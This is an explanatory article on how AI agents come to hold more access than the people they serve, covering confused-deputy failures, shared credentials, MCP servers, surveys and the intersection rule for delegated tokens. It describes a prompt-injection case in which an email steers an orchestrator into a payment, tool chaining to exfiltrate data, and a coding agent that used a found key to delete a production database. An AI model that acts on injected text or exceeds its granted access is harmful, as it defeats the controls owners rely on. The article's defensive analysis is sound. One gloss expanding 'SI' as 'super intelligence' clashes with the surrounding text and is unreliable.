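# Whether AI agents with more access than any person they serve can be governed

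## What permissions are and what the question asks

Access control is the part of computer security concerned with who may do what to which files, records and machines. An AI agent is a program in which a language model receives a goal in ordinary words, chooses the steps towards it and carries them out through other software, for example by querying a database, sending an email or changing a record. Organisations often connect one agent to many systems and let many people use it. The agent can then do things that the person instructing it is not allowed to do, and sometimes things that nobody in the organisation is allowed to do alone.

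Opinions differ on how new the problem is. The security company Wing Security argues in a 2026 article for The Hacker News that agents break existing access models. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the same year by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributes much of the trouble to problems that identity management has had for decades.

### How a system decides

Suppose a company employs Ana, Ben and Chloe. Ana may read the revenue figures and add suppliers to the list of firms the company pays. Ben may read the revenue figures and approve payments. Chloe may read the source code of the company's software and deploy new versions. The company doesn't allow anyone to both add suppliers and approve payments, because that person could invent a supplier and pay it.

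Each of these abilities is a permission, a recorded right to perform one kind of operation on one resource. When Ana asks the revenue database for last month's figures, the software first establishes who is asking (authentication), usually from a credential, such as a password, key or token, that the system accepts as proof. It then checks whether Ana may read revenue (authorisation), and returns the figures or refuses. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, separate the two checks because they fail in different ways. An agent can present a valid token and still lack authority for the operation it is attempting.

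The record of permissions can be kept with the resource or with the holder. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes both arrangements. An access control list belongs to the resource and lists everyone who may use it. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that gives access to whoever presents it. Many of the keys that programs use to call one another work more like tickets than lists. A static key does not prove identity, as NIST points out, so any person or program that gets hold of it can use the service. If an agent uses Ben's key, the payment system treats the agent's requests as Ben's.

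A "principal" is whatever holds permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder also defined it as "the unit of accountability", so the word covers both who may act and who answers for the action. Ana is both. A service account belongs to a program, such as the monthly payroll job, so someone other than the account's holder must answer for what it does. When several people share an account, the log identifies the group but not the person who acted. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, tells organisations to consider this lack of accountability before they permit shared accounts.

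Two principles guide what an organisation should put in the record. Least privilege means a principal should hold only the permissions its work needs, and the NIST catalogue applies this to both users and programs acting for them. Separation of duty splits a sensitive operation between people, so that abusing it requires at least two of them to act together. The principles can conflict. If Ana's job grew to include paying suppliers, she would need the permission Ben holds, but the company's rule would still forbid her to hold it.

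Separation of duty is also harder for software to enforce, because the supplier list and the payment system may be separate programs, neither of which has the other's records. NIST warns that violations can span systems, so organisations have to consider all their systems together.

### What an agent adds

A payroll program follows the same steps every month, in an order that a programmer wrote down. An administrator can list what the program needs to access and grant exactly that. No such list exists for an agent. Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that the user supplies a goal and the agent works out the operations as it goes, so the plan is often incomplete when somebody has to grant the authority.

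In the paper's example, an assistant prepares a report from approved records and sends it to a designated recipient. It can process the records locally or through a hosted service, which would then receive them too. It passes the draft to another agent for review, which brings in another principal, and then sends the report outside the organisation. Each step crosses a boundary that needs its own permission, because permission to read a document does not include permission to transmit it.

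Something similar could happen if Ana asked an agent why revenue fell in March. The agent might suspect a pricing error from the figures, find it in the source code and deploy a correction. In one reasonable task, it would have gone from using Ana's permissions to using Chloe's, and nobody, including Ana, would have listed those steps beforehand.

This makes least privilege hard to apply. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. It also asks how sensitive an answer becomes when an agent assembles it from several sources, and whether the user may see it. These questions remain open for NIST, whose cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) was still soliciting comments in November 2026, according to its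 project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence").

An organisation also cannot grant broad access and rely on the agent to use little of it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios. The results varied from model to model, but six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in more than 30% of cases.

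An agent also splits up roles that one person used to hold. When Ana works by hand, she wants the result, chooses the steps and presents the credential. With an agent, as Surapani and colleagues observe, the requester, the program choosing the action, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be separate. This separation can lead to the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program to use its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. The agent can also be misled by something other than the requester. For example, a document it reads may contain text that it follows as an instruction (prompt injection), although a document has no authority to grant anything.

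### Three ways of having more access

The complaint that an agent has "more access than people" can refer to three comparisons. In each, an agent has more access than a person if it holds at least one permission the person lacks, even if it holds fewer in total.

An agent may have more access than the person making a request. If the company's agent has Ben's two permissions and Ana can use it, she can get payments through. The same agent has no more access than Ben, so the result depends on who is asking. The effect is older than AI. NIST cautions that people who run software with higher privileges than their own may indirectly gain privileges that nobody assigned to them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a hypothetical example for agents in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United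 Kingdom. In the example, an agent that installs security patches has broad write access to a company's devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

An agent's access may exceed that of every single person. For example, suppose an agent can read revenue and deploy code. Ana and Ben cannot deploy, and Chloe cannot read revenue, so no employee has both permissions. No rule forbids that combination, though. If the company hired a fourth person with exactly those two permissions, the agent's access would no longer exceed everyone's. The article in The Hacker News claims that agents shared by whole teams often have permissions that "exceed any single user's access". It doesn't count such agents, so it is better evidence of what people fear than of how common the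 situation is.

An agent may also have more access than the rules would allow any person. For example, an agent may be able to both create suppliers and approve payments at a company that bars anyone from doing both. The company could not give a new hire the same access without changing the rule or making an exception. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and can then modify contracts and approve payments. The scenario includes no explicit rule against combining these powers, but separation of duty exists to prevent such combinations.

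With Ana as the requester, four small sets of permissions show how the comparisons come apart:

| The agent may | Exceeds Ana | Exceeds every single person | Exceeds what the rules allow any person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read revenue | No | No | No |
| Read revenue, approve payments | Yes | No | No |
| Read revenue, deploy code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Create suppliers, approve payments | Yes | Yes | Yes |

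As long as the staff comply with the rule, an agent with the forbidden pair exceeds every person, and therefore exceeds whoever is asking. Neither implication holds in reverse.

The three employees in the example hold two permissions each and five different ones between them. Ana and Ben share one, and no permission belongs to all three. Five permissions make 32 possible sets, including the empty one. Nine of these are subsets of one employee's permissions. Of the other 23, eight contain the forbidden pair and fifteen do not. So nearly three quarters of the possible sets go beyond what any one employee holds, and most of those break no rule.

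An agent with all five permissions has more access than people do, in every sense the table lists, yet each of those permissions belongs to somebody. The agent could also hold a sixth permission that no employee has, such as deleting revenue records.

These comparisons use recorded permissions. An agent's effective authority, meaning what it can actually bring about, may be wider. For example, *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve another principal's access to it.

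### What "ungovernable" would mean

Having more access than other people is not in itself a failure of control. System administrators can do things that ordinary users may not, and NIST treats their accounts as a normal part of an organisation, to assign by role, monitor, and revoke when the role no longer fits. If "ungovernable" is to be a claim that evidence could support or refute, it needs a meaning other than "powerful". Access is governed if it passes five tests:

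1. Someone entitled to grant the access did so. The head of finance can let an agent read revenue, but probably has no say over Chloe's source code.
2. The access has enforced limits. A line in the agent's instructions telling it not to approve large payments is a request, whereas a payment system that rejects them enforces a limit.
3. An investigator can trace each action to a responsible person. A log entry showing that "the finance agent" approved a payment is not enough if nothing connects it to Ana or to whoever answers for the agent.
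4. Someone can review the access and find out whether the agent still needs it.
5. Someone can withdraw the access, and the agent then really loses it.

Little in this list is specific to AI. For ordinary accounts, the NIST catalogue already calls for approval before an account is created, specified privileges, monitoring, periodic review, and disabling accounts that have expired or no longer belong to anyone. For agents, Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a human, within what that human delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three from end to end.

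That is evidence that many agents are ungoverned, which is a weaker claim than that they are ungovernable. An agent is ungoverned if its access fails one of the tests today, perhaps only because nobody appointed an owner. It is ungovernable if no practical arrangement would let it keep that access and pass the tests. One working arrangement would disprove the stronger claim for agents of that kind. A proof that nobody can work out what an agent is able to do would support that claim, as would experiments in which agents repeatedly got past enforced limits.

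Each comparison affects the tests differently. If an agent has more access than Ana, she has in effect received that extra access, possibly without a decision by anyone entitled to give it to her. If it has more access than any employee, there may be no single manager with the authority to grant all of its access or the knowledge to review it. If it can do what the rules forbid any person to do, it lacks a limit that the company thought important enough to write down.

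There are three competing views on how an organisation should respond. The first is that an agent must never go beyond the permissions of the person asking. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) requires every action to be checked against both the agent's own identity and the authority it inherits by delegation, so even an agent with all five permissions could only read revenue and create suppliers when working for Ana. The second is that an agent can have its own access, issued to its own identity as an employee's is, even though it will sometimes use permissions that the requester lacks. The third is that access should depend on the task. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) limits an agent to the minimum access its current task requires, with explicit authorisation needed for anything more.

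## How agents come to hold more access than the people they serve

An agent uses credentials to get into other systems, so its access depends on whose credentials it has and how it got them. It can end up with too much access in seven main ways. The mildest gives it more access than its task needs but no more than the requester has. The other six can give it more access than the requester has, and some can give it more than any employee has or more than the rules allow any employee to have.

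### Using a person's credentials

An agent often uses the requester's own token. When Ana asks for last month's revenue, the agent enters the database as Ana, with a token that would also let it add suppliers. Such tokens usually follow OAuth, a standard that lets people connect a program to their accounts without giving it their passwords. An OAuth token comes with scopes, which are broad permissions such as reading files or sending email. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that a scope covers a type of operation rather than the particular one a task requires, so permission to send email doesn't specify the message or the recipient. Surapani and colleagues add that a scope for reading files doesn't identify the documents the task concerns and doesn't expire when the task is done.

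The agent passes all three comparisons here, because it can do what Ana can and nothing else. Its access exceeds only what the task needs. That excess still matters, because people leave most of their permissions unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which account holders used only 1% of their permissions. Some of the unused permissions may date from earlier jobs. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* notes that an agent can inherit privileges an employee accumulated over years, whether or not they relate to its task.

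If the agent impersonates Ana, the database logs the agent's actions as hers. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, says agents often impersonate users by operating websites through a browser. It recommends delegation instead, with a token that names both the user and the agent. That makes the log more accurate, but the token can still carry all of Ana's permissions.

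An agent can also carry the credentials of the person who built it. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, the builder can connect an agent to another service with a personal login. When a colleague later uses the agent, the service applies the builder's permissions. Microsoft warns in its documentation that the colleague may then see data or perform actions that only the builder's account allows. Administrators can turn this option off, but it is on by default.

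If Ben builds an agent this way and shares it, the agent has more access than Ana but no more than Ben, so it has neither more access than every employee nor more than the rules allow. But Ana can now add a supplier under her own name and pay that supplier through Ben's agent. Together, she and the agent have the two permissions that the company forbids anyone to combine. Neither has both, so a check of each one's recorded permissions would find nothing wrong.

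### Shared accounts and connected tools

When a whole department uses an agent, its administrator often gives it a service account with enough access for every role. Other systems then treat each request as coming from that account, whoever is asking. The Hacker News gives the example of a marketing agent with broad access to customer data. John, a new employee with deliberately limited permissions, asks it why customers are leaving and gets back sensitive details about specific customers that he could not have opened himself, even though nobody had misconfigured anything. Because the agent's account covers several roles, it may well have more access than anyone in the department. If the company keeps two of those roles separate, the agent also has a combination of access that the rules allow no single employee to have.

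A shared account can also arise without anyone planning it. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a separate program that holds the credentials for a service and carries out the agent's calls. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the service receives every request from the MCP server, with nothing to identify the agent or person who made it. The researchers analysed the code of 6,137 MCP servers and ran some of them to check the results. In 2,846 (46.4%), the authorisation check was missing, or the server stored one person's authorisation and let later callers act on it. The figure counts weaknesses in software, not organisations where somebody has exploited them.

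Agents also accumulate access through separate connections. An agent with a revenue tool and a deployment tool has the permissions of both, each under its own credential. The revenue database and the deployment system can each correctly approve a valid request, but neither has any record of the agent's combined access. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warns that an attacker who manipulates such an agent gains the combined abilities of every tool it has loaded. This access also tends to grow because, according to the catalogue, new features request more permissions and nobody removes the old ones when a feature is dropped. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. Its code hasn't changed, so a review that looks only at new code would miss the added access.

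An agent can also combine tools to do what no single tool does. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gives an example in which the user has authorised each of three tools. The agent reads sensitive data with the first, compresses and so disguises it with the second, and sends it out with the third, a general network tool.

### Counting the permissions

At the company, Ana has access to revenue and suppliers, Ben to revenue and payments, and Chloe to source code and deployment. The numbers under each name are the permissions the agent has but that person lacks, which show how much access these arrangements add.

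| Source of the agent's access | Permissions | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Exceeds every single person | Exceeds what the rules allow any person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's own credentials | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | No | No |
| Service account for Ana's and Ben's roles | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Service account for all three roles | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Tools for revenue, payments and code | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Yes | No |
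| The same tools plus one for suppliers | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |

Even a small shared account can break the rule. An account that serves only Ana and Ben has three permissions, one more than either of them has, and those three include the forbidden pair.

Connecting one more ordinary tool can give an agent a risky combination of permissions. Suppose an agent has four permissions across its revenue, payments and code tools, and the company allows all six pairs of them. An administrator then connects the supplier list, which adds one permission but four new pairs. One of those pairs lets the agent both add suppliers and approve payments. Someone reviewing only the supplier tool would see a routine request.

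### Passing work to another agent

Many systems divide work between agents. A main agent, the orchestrator, splits up the task and gives the parts to sub-agents, which may have credentials of their own. Surapani and colleagues trace how a limit can disappear on the way:

1. A user authorises the orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains text from an outsider.
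3. The text asks for something more, such as a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance sub-agent, but does not pass on the restriction to reading.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and carries out the payment.
6. The service at the end can confirm who called it. It cannot tell that an email prompted the payment, or that the user had only authorised reading.

The text in the email is a prompt injection, and the sub-agent acts as a confused deputy. If the orchestrator had passed on a read-only credential, the payment would have failed at step five, however convincing the email was.

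Whether the payment exceeds the user's permissions depends on who asked for the summary. Ana is not allowed to approve payments, so it would exceed hers. Ben could have made the payment himself, so it would exceed only what he requested. In both cases, the payment service receives the call from the same sub-agent. An orchestrator with many specialised sub-agents can also hold more access than any employee, just as an agent with many tools can.

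Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, measured how many actions a compromised sub-agent could perform. They simulated an environment with 8,100 possible actions and generated 2,000 random cases of one agent passing work to another. When the main agent handed over its broad credential unchanged, the sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions. When a separate program issued a narrower credential for each subtask, the average fell to 1.5. The size of that gap depends on how large an environment they chose to build. More generally, the sub-agent's reach grows with the organisation's systems when it receives the broad credential, but stays the size of the subtask when it receives a narrower one.

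Dantuluri and Sundi also looked at three toolkits for building agents, running LangGraph and reading the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None narrows permissions by default when one agent passes work to another, so developers have to add that themselves. None is presented as an authorisation system, either. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product that enforces such limits.

### Found keys and leftover access

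An agent may come across a key while it works and use it. The receiving system then attributes the request to the key's owner, or checks only that the key is valid. What the agent gains depends on the key. One for a test database might add nothing that Ana lacks, while an administrator's key could give the agent more access than any employee has and let it bypass every rule. Nobody decided to give the agent this access, so a review of its intended permissions will not find it. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS used an unrelated key it had found to delete the company's production database, as Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles* recounts.

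Agents don't need to search hard for credentials. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 technical employees about how they typically handle keys, tokens and service account credentials, with several answers allowed. While 60% use a dedicated secrets store, 30% keep them in a settings file, 26% in plain text in a remote code repository, and 25% directly in code, scripts or configuration files. Another 23% send them to teammates by Slack, email or similar means. A coding agent reads many of these places as part of its ordinary work.

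Finally, access can outlast the task. However the agent got its credential, the receiving system can check whether it is still valid but not whether the work is over. Expiry dates solve only part of the problem because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, a task can finish before its token expires, and a call that was valid as the first step of a task may no longer be valid as the fiftieth. People can also gradually give an agent more access than they intended. *Options, Not Clicks* describes users who do this by choosing "Always Allow" or by approving each request out of habit.

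An agent that keeps old access can break a rule that no person has broken. Suppose Ana moves from managing suppliers to approving payments. The company withdraws the first permission before it grants the second, so she never has both. But her agent has its own connection to the supplier list, and nobody closes it when the agent gets a connection to the payment system. The agent can now read revenue, add suppliers and approve payments. No employee, including Ana, has that much access, and the company doesn't allow it, even though each permission was proper when it was granted.

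### Why organisations allow it

Agents sometimes get more access than their users because it is convenient. Duffy (2026) described on a Microsoft support forum an agent he had built to look things up in ServiceNow, a system for managing IT work. The agent asked his colleagues to log in, but they had no ServiceNow accounts and so couldn't use it. He wanted it to use his own read-only access instead, and he eventually found the setting for that. His reasons were sensible and the risk was probably small, but he had also decided, apparently by himself, that his whole team could read what his account could read.

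Setting up separate credentials takes work, too. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey in which 43% of respondents said building and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes one to ten days, and another 7% said it takes longer. Baron suggests that shared accounts and inherited permissions become practical shortcuts when the proper route takes days. Employers also add pressure. *Uncovering the Hidden Risks of the AI Race*, a survey of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers by Delinea (2026), which sells identity security software, found that 90% of organizations press their security teams to loosen identity controls for AI projects. Atwell reports that 65% of developers say their employer expects or encourages them to use agents, while 33% say they have a secure way to do so.

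Excess access is harder to fix with better tools when an agent runs unattended, because no requester is there to sign in. Microsoft warns administrators that if they ban makers' credentials in Copilot Studio, agents that run on a schedule or in the background will fail, because every tool call will then need a live user. Unattended agents usually have to rely on a credential that is always valid instead. In Delinea's survey, 59% of organizations said they had no workable alternative to permanent privileged access for agents and other automated accounts.

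The last reason is that agents are often meant to combine sources. An agent limited to Ana's permissions would never find the pricing error behind the fall in March revenue, because she is not allowed to read source code. Surapani and colleagues describe the risk this creates, which is that an assistant with access to calendar, location, email and contacts can combine them to infer relationships that no single source disclosed. Narrower permissions would remove both the risk and the benefit, whereas an organisation can remove excess access granted for convenience and lose only some time.

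### How common it is

Most of the figures come from surveys, and companies that sell access controls paid for all the surveys described here. Most respondents were responsible for security or IT, so they may be more alert to the problem than others, or more inclined to play down their own part in it.

The survey in Baron's report is the most informative about credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association, ran it online in January 2026 and received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. The vendor Aembit financed it and helped to write the questions. One question asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action, and respondents could give more than one answer:

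| Identity the agent uses | Share of organizations |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| Its own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

When asked what typically determines an agent's access, 23% of respondents named the permissions of the human making the request, 18% the agent's own permissions and 11% a shared account. Just over half said that agents at least sometimes inherit access intended for a human or another system. Borrowed and shared credentials are therefore probably common, but the percentages count organizations, not agents, so a company with one agent on a shared account counts the same as a company with hundreds. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry source whose figures differ somewhat. In that source, 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, which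 is close to Baron's figure for shared accounts, but only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities.

In Baron's most striking result, 74% of respondents agreed that AI agents often receive more access than they need for their tasks. This result is also the weakest evidence, because only 21% agreed strongly and respondents were giving an opinion about agents in general. The question also compared an agent's access with its task, not with the access of the person it serves, so an agent that used exactly Ana's permissions to read one revenue figure would count as having more than it needs.

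The survey in Atwell's article has the same limitation. 1Password, which sells software for managing passwords and other credentials, commissioned it and published the results in July 2026. The respondents, surveyed between May 26 and June 3, were full-time employees of US firms with at least 250 staff, half in IT or security and half in software development. Among the developers, 40% give agents access that nobody revokes when the task is complete. 1Password reports in another post that 53% of technical employees give agents overly permissive access. Atwell writes that agents reach data they have no approval for at 41% of organisations, but concedes that visibility is too poor for anyone to offer more than a best guess.

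For *The AI Enforcement Gap*, released in September 2026, Delinea (2026) surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organizations that use AI and have at least 500 staff. Among the leaders, 87% said that in the past year they had confirmed or suspected a case of AI reaching sensitive data it was not supposed to use. Clubic reports that three quarters of those leaders had confirmed it, or about 65% of all the leaders surveyed. Clubic also reports that in half of cases the organization lets the agent act with the rights of whoever launched it. According to Help Net Security, 42% of organizations have no automatic way to remove an agent's access when a session ends.

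The October survey, Delinea's *Application Access Governance Report* (2026), comes closest to addressing forbidden combinations of access. It covered 1,000 senior finance and finance technology leaders in the United States and the United Kingdom. Only 46% continuously monitor the access that builds up across several applications, which is where a conflict such as being able to both add suppliers and approve payments would show. In its announcement, Delinea says that "a sizable share" had AI-related conflicts of this kind in the past year, and agents that kept running after the person who deployed them had left, but it gives no percentage for either.

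IT and security leaders seem to overestimate how well they limit their agents' access. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) found that 94% were confident that their agents had only the access they needed, but 33% set agents up with least privilege. The same survey found that 31% of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned, and that many of these pilots left working credentials behind.

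Only one of these surveys compares agents with people. Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) asked 205 infrastructure security leaders, by telephone in December 2025, how the privileges they grant AI systems compare with those they would give a human for the same tasks. Seventy per cent said the AI had more (51% slightly more and 19% significantly more). This does not exactly match any of the three comparisons, because the human is a hypothetical employee doing the agent's job. An agent could have more access than that employee and still have less than Ben. The result does suggest that many organisations restrict access less strictly for AI systems than for staff.

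Teleport gives more emphasis to its finding that 76% of organisations whose AI had too much access reported incidents, including suspected ones, compared with 17% of those that limited access to what the task needed. Excess access may well cause incidents, but organisations also learn from incidents that their agents had too much access, so the survey cannot show how much each effect contributes to the gap.

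All of these figures are self-reported. None of the surveys reports how many agents can do more than every employee, which would require comparing actual permission records. Similar counts exist for ordinary automation. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that developers use to build and test software), which found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. The steps of those jobs are written in advance, so organisations give programs too much access even when they could work out exactly what those programs need.

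## The view that an agent must never exceed the person asking

On this view, an agent working for Ana may do only what Ana could do herself, whatever permissions the agent has. The classic argument for this view comes from an accident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the accident, with some details changed, and gave the confused deputy problem its name.

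### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into code a machine can execute. The accident happened in these steps:

1. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
2. Tymshare's staff also wanted the compiler to record which features of the programming language people used, in a file called STAT in the same directory.
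3. To make that possible, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.
4. SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the company's billing information.
5. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output.
6. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system saw the licence and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

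An access list would not have protected BILL from a user who had no right to write to it. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, retells the story with a billing file whose access list includes the compiler but not ordinary users. Because the request comes from the compiler, the operating system finds the compiler on the list and opens the file. The operating system applies an accurate list correctly, but it never checks the user's own rights. Taking the compiler off the list would not solve the problem, because in this version the compiler needs the file to record how much computing time each customer has used.

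Hardy considers having the compiler check the file names it receives, but finds that each version of this fails. The compiler could refuse files outside the user's directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but that name did not exist when programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access there. Refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct until somebody granted the licence.

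Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters". It had the user's authority to write the debugging output and its own licence to write the statistics, but it couldn't indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, so that a request to open BILL on the user's authority would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two, and files weren't the only things that needed protection. Hardy concluded that programs should use capabilities, the unforgeable tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder had described. The compiler would have its own ticket for STAT, and the user would supply a ticket for the debugging file. A user without a ticket for BILL could not make the compiler open it just by giving its name.

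### The same failure in an agent

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a definition for AI agents. They represent permissions as a graph, in which an arrow from a person or program to a resource means that the first may access the second. If R is the set of all arrows, an agent becomes a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and

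(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In one example, an employee asks an agent to "show me all employee salaries." The employee doesn't have access to the HR database, but the agent does because it also handles administrative work. If the agent answers, it is a confused deputy. A filter for instructions from outsiders would not flag the request, because the employee is logged in and really did make it.

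*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) has a similar definition, which it applies to Hardy's compiler. It has four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. None requires an attacker. Ana would meet them if she asked the agent to settle an invoice without knowing that this takes a permission only Ben has.

Agents make the problem harder to find. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the wording of its prompt. With great effort, Hardy's colleagues could have examined every place where the compiler wrote a file, but nobody can examine every decision an agent might make.

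The deputy can also be a second agent, like the finance sub-agent that made a payment because an orchestrator asked it to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the second agent complies partly because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them. The first agent can also launch a new agent that has the permission it lacks. Restricting one agent therefore achieves little if it can pass its requests to another with more access.

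### The argument and its premises

The case that excess access cannot be governed has three premises:

1. A permission records a decision about a person. The company decided that Ben may approve payments and that Ana may not.
2. An agent with more access than the requester lets people get around such decisions.
3. Every check still passes, so nothing signals a breach.

If all three are true, an agent fails two of the tests of governed access whenever it uses its extra access for a requester. In Ana's case, nobody with the authority to give her the power to pay suppliers has done so, and the limit on her is no longer enforced.

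The second premise has direct support from Anthropic, which builds such agents. Its product Claude Tag puts the AI model Claude into shared channels of the chat program Slack and gives it its own accounts in other systems. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) acknowledges that someone with no direct access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings allow Claude to. Borah (2026), in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, calls this "authorization laundering" and adds that a product manager could trigger a software rollback that they could never run themselves. Borah works for Akto, which sells security for AI agents, but his description of repository access matches Anthropic's. An administrator did choose the channel's access, but made no decision about the product manager. As Borah notes, people join channels for visibility or convenience, and whoever adds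 them may not realise that this also gives them access.

The third premise is true of much current software. Surapani and colleagues looked at the access controls that Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide for agents in their clouds. These can restrict which tools or services an agent calls, but the service being called receives the agent's identity and no information about what the human delegated, so it would approve the same call for Ana and for Ben. The damage can also be harder to notice than it was at Tymshare, where the billing information was gone. A leaked salary is still in the database, and only a log might show that somebody had read it.

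The first premise is the weakest, because a missing permission doesn't always mean that somebody refused it. The company deliberately keeps Ana from approving payments, but Chloe may be unable to read the revenue figures only because she has never needed them. In that case, an agent that showed them to her would not be overriding anyone's decision. Defenders can reply that the two cases look the same in the record. Treating every gap as a refusal causes Chloe the minor inconvenience of asking an administrator for access, while treating gaps as oversights lets Ana pay suppliers. That is a good reason to refuse by default, but it doesn't show that every use of extra access is a breach.

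### The intersection rule

The remedy is to calculate an agent's permissions afresh for each request. If A is the set of permissions the agent holds and U is the set the requester holds, the agent may use only the permissions in both:

effective permissions = A ∩ U

Suppose the company's agent can read revenue, add suppliers, approve payments and deploy code. When Ana asks it for something, it keeps two of those four permissions.

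| Requester | Requester's permissions | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Read revenue, add suppliers | Read revenue, add suppliers |
| Ben | Read revenue, approve payments | Read revenue, approve payments |
| Chloe | Read source code, deploy code | Deploy code |
| Nobody (a scheduled job) | None | Nothing |

Because A ∩ U is a subset of U, the agent can never exceed the requester. It also cannot have more access than everyone, since the requester is one of those people. If no employee may both add suppliers and approve payments, no single request can use both permissions. The rule therefore removes all three kinds of excess from each request, even though the agent's own record still contains both permissions.

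It also limits what the requester can do through the agent. Chloe is allowed to read source code, but she can't do so through this agent, because the agent lacks that permission.

Ordinary business software already works this way. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*, a guide for developers, explains that a program acting for a signed-in user gets only the permissions that the program and the user both have. Even if an administrator gives a program the permission User.ReadWrite.All, which covers every user's profile in the organisation, people who run the program cannot change one another's profiles unless they have that right. The rule is therefore practical at scale, at least when a user is signed in and Microsoft's systems hold the data.

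WorkOS's *Delegated access for AI agents* (2026) applies the same calculation to each tool call an agent makes. WorkOS sells login and authorisation software, so it has an interest in the approach. In its example, a manager may read and update support tickets, read customer records, read billing summaries and use the administration panel. The support agent may only read and update tickets and read customer records. To look up a customer, it obtains a token that only permits reading customer records.

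### Carrying both names in a token

A service can apply the rule only if it knows who the requester is and which agent is acting. The usual way to supply both names is token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define as an internet standard (RFC 8693). If Ana asks the agent for revenue figures, the exchange can go like this:

1. Ana signs in and receives a token that identifies her.
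2. The agent sends her token to an authorisation server, the program that issues tokens for the company. It adds a token that identifies itself, and specifies the service it wants to call and the permissions it wants.
3. The server checks both tokens and applies the company's policy. Ana's token can include an entry, called "may_act", that names who may act for her.
4. The server issues a new token with Ana as the subject and the agent as the actor. The token can be limited to one service and a short time. One in the standard's examples lasts 60 seconds.
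5. The agent presents this token to the revenue database, which can see that the agent is acting for Ana.

A token of this kind is often called an on-behalf-of token. If the agent sends only Ana's token at the second step, it is impersonating her. Impersonation also keeps the agent within Ana's permissions, which meets the minimal requirement that an agent never exceed the person asking, but the database then cannot apply the agent's own limits.

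WorkOS describes the token exchange as the step that limits the agent to permissions that both it and the user have. The standard, by Jones and colleagues, doesn't require this. It allows a token to name both the user and the agent, but whoever runs the server decides whether to include both names and how to work out the token's permissions.

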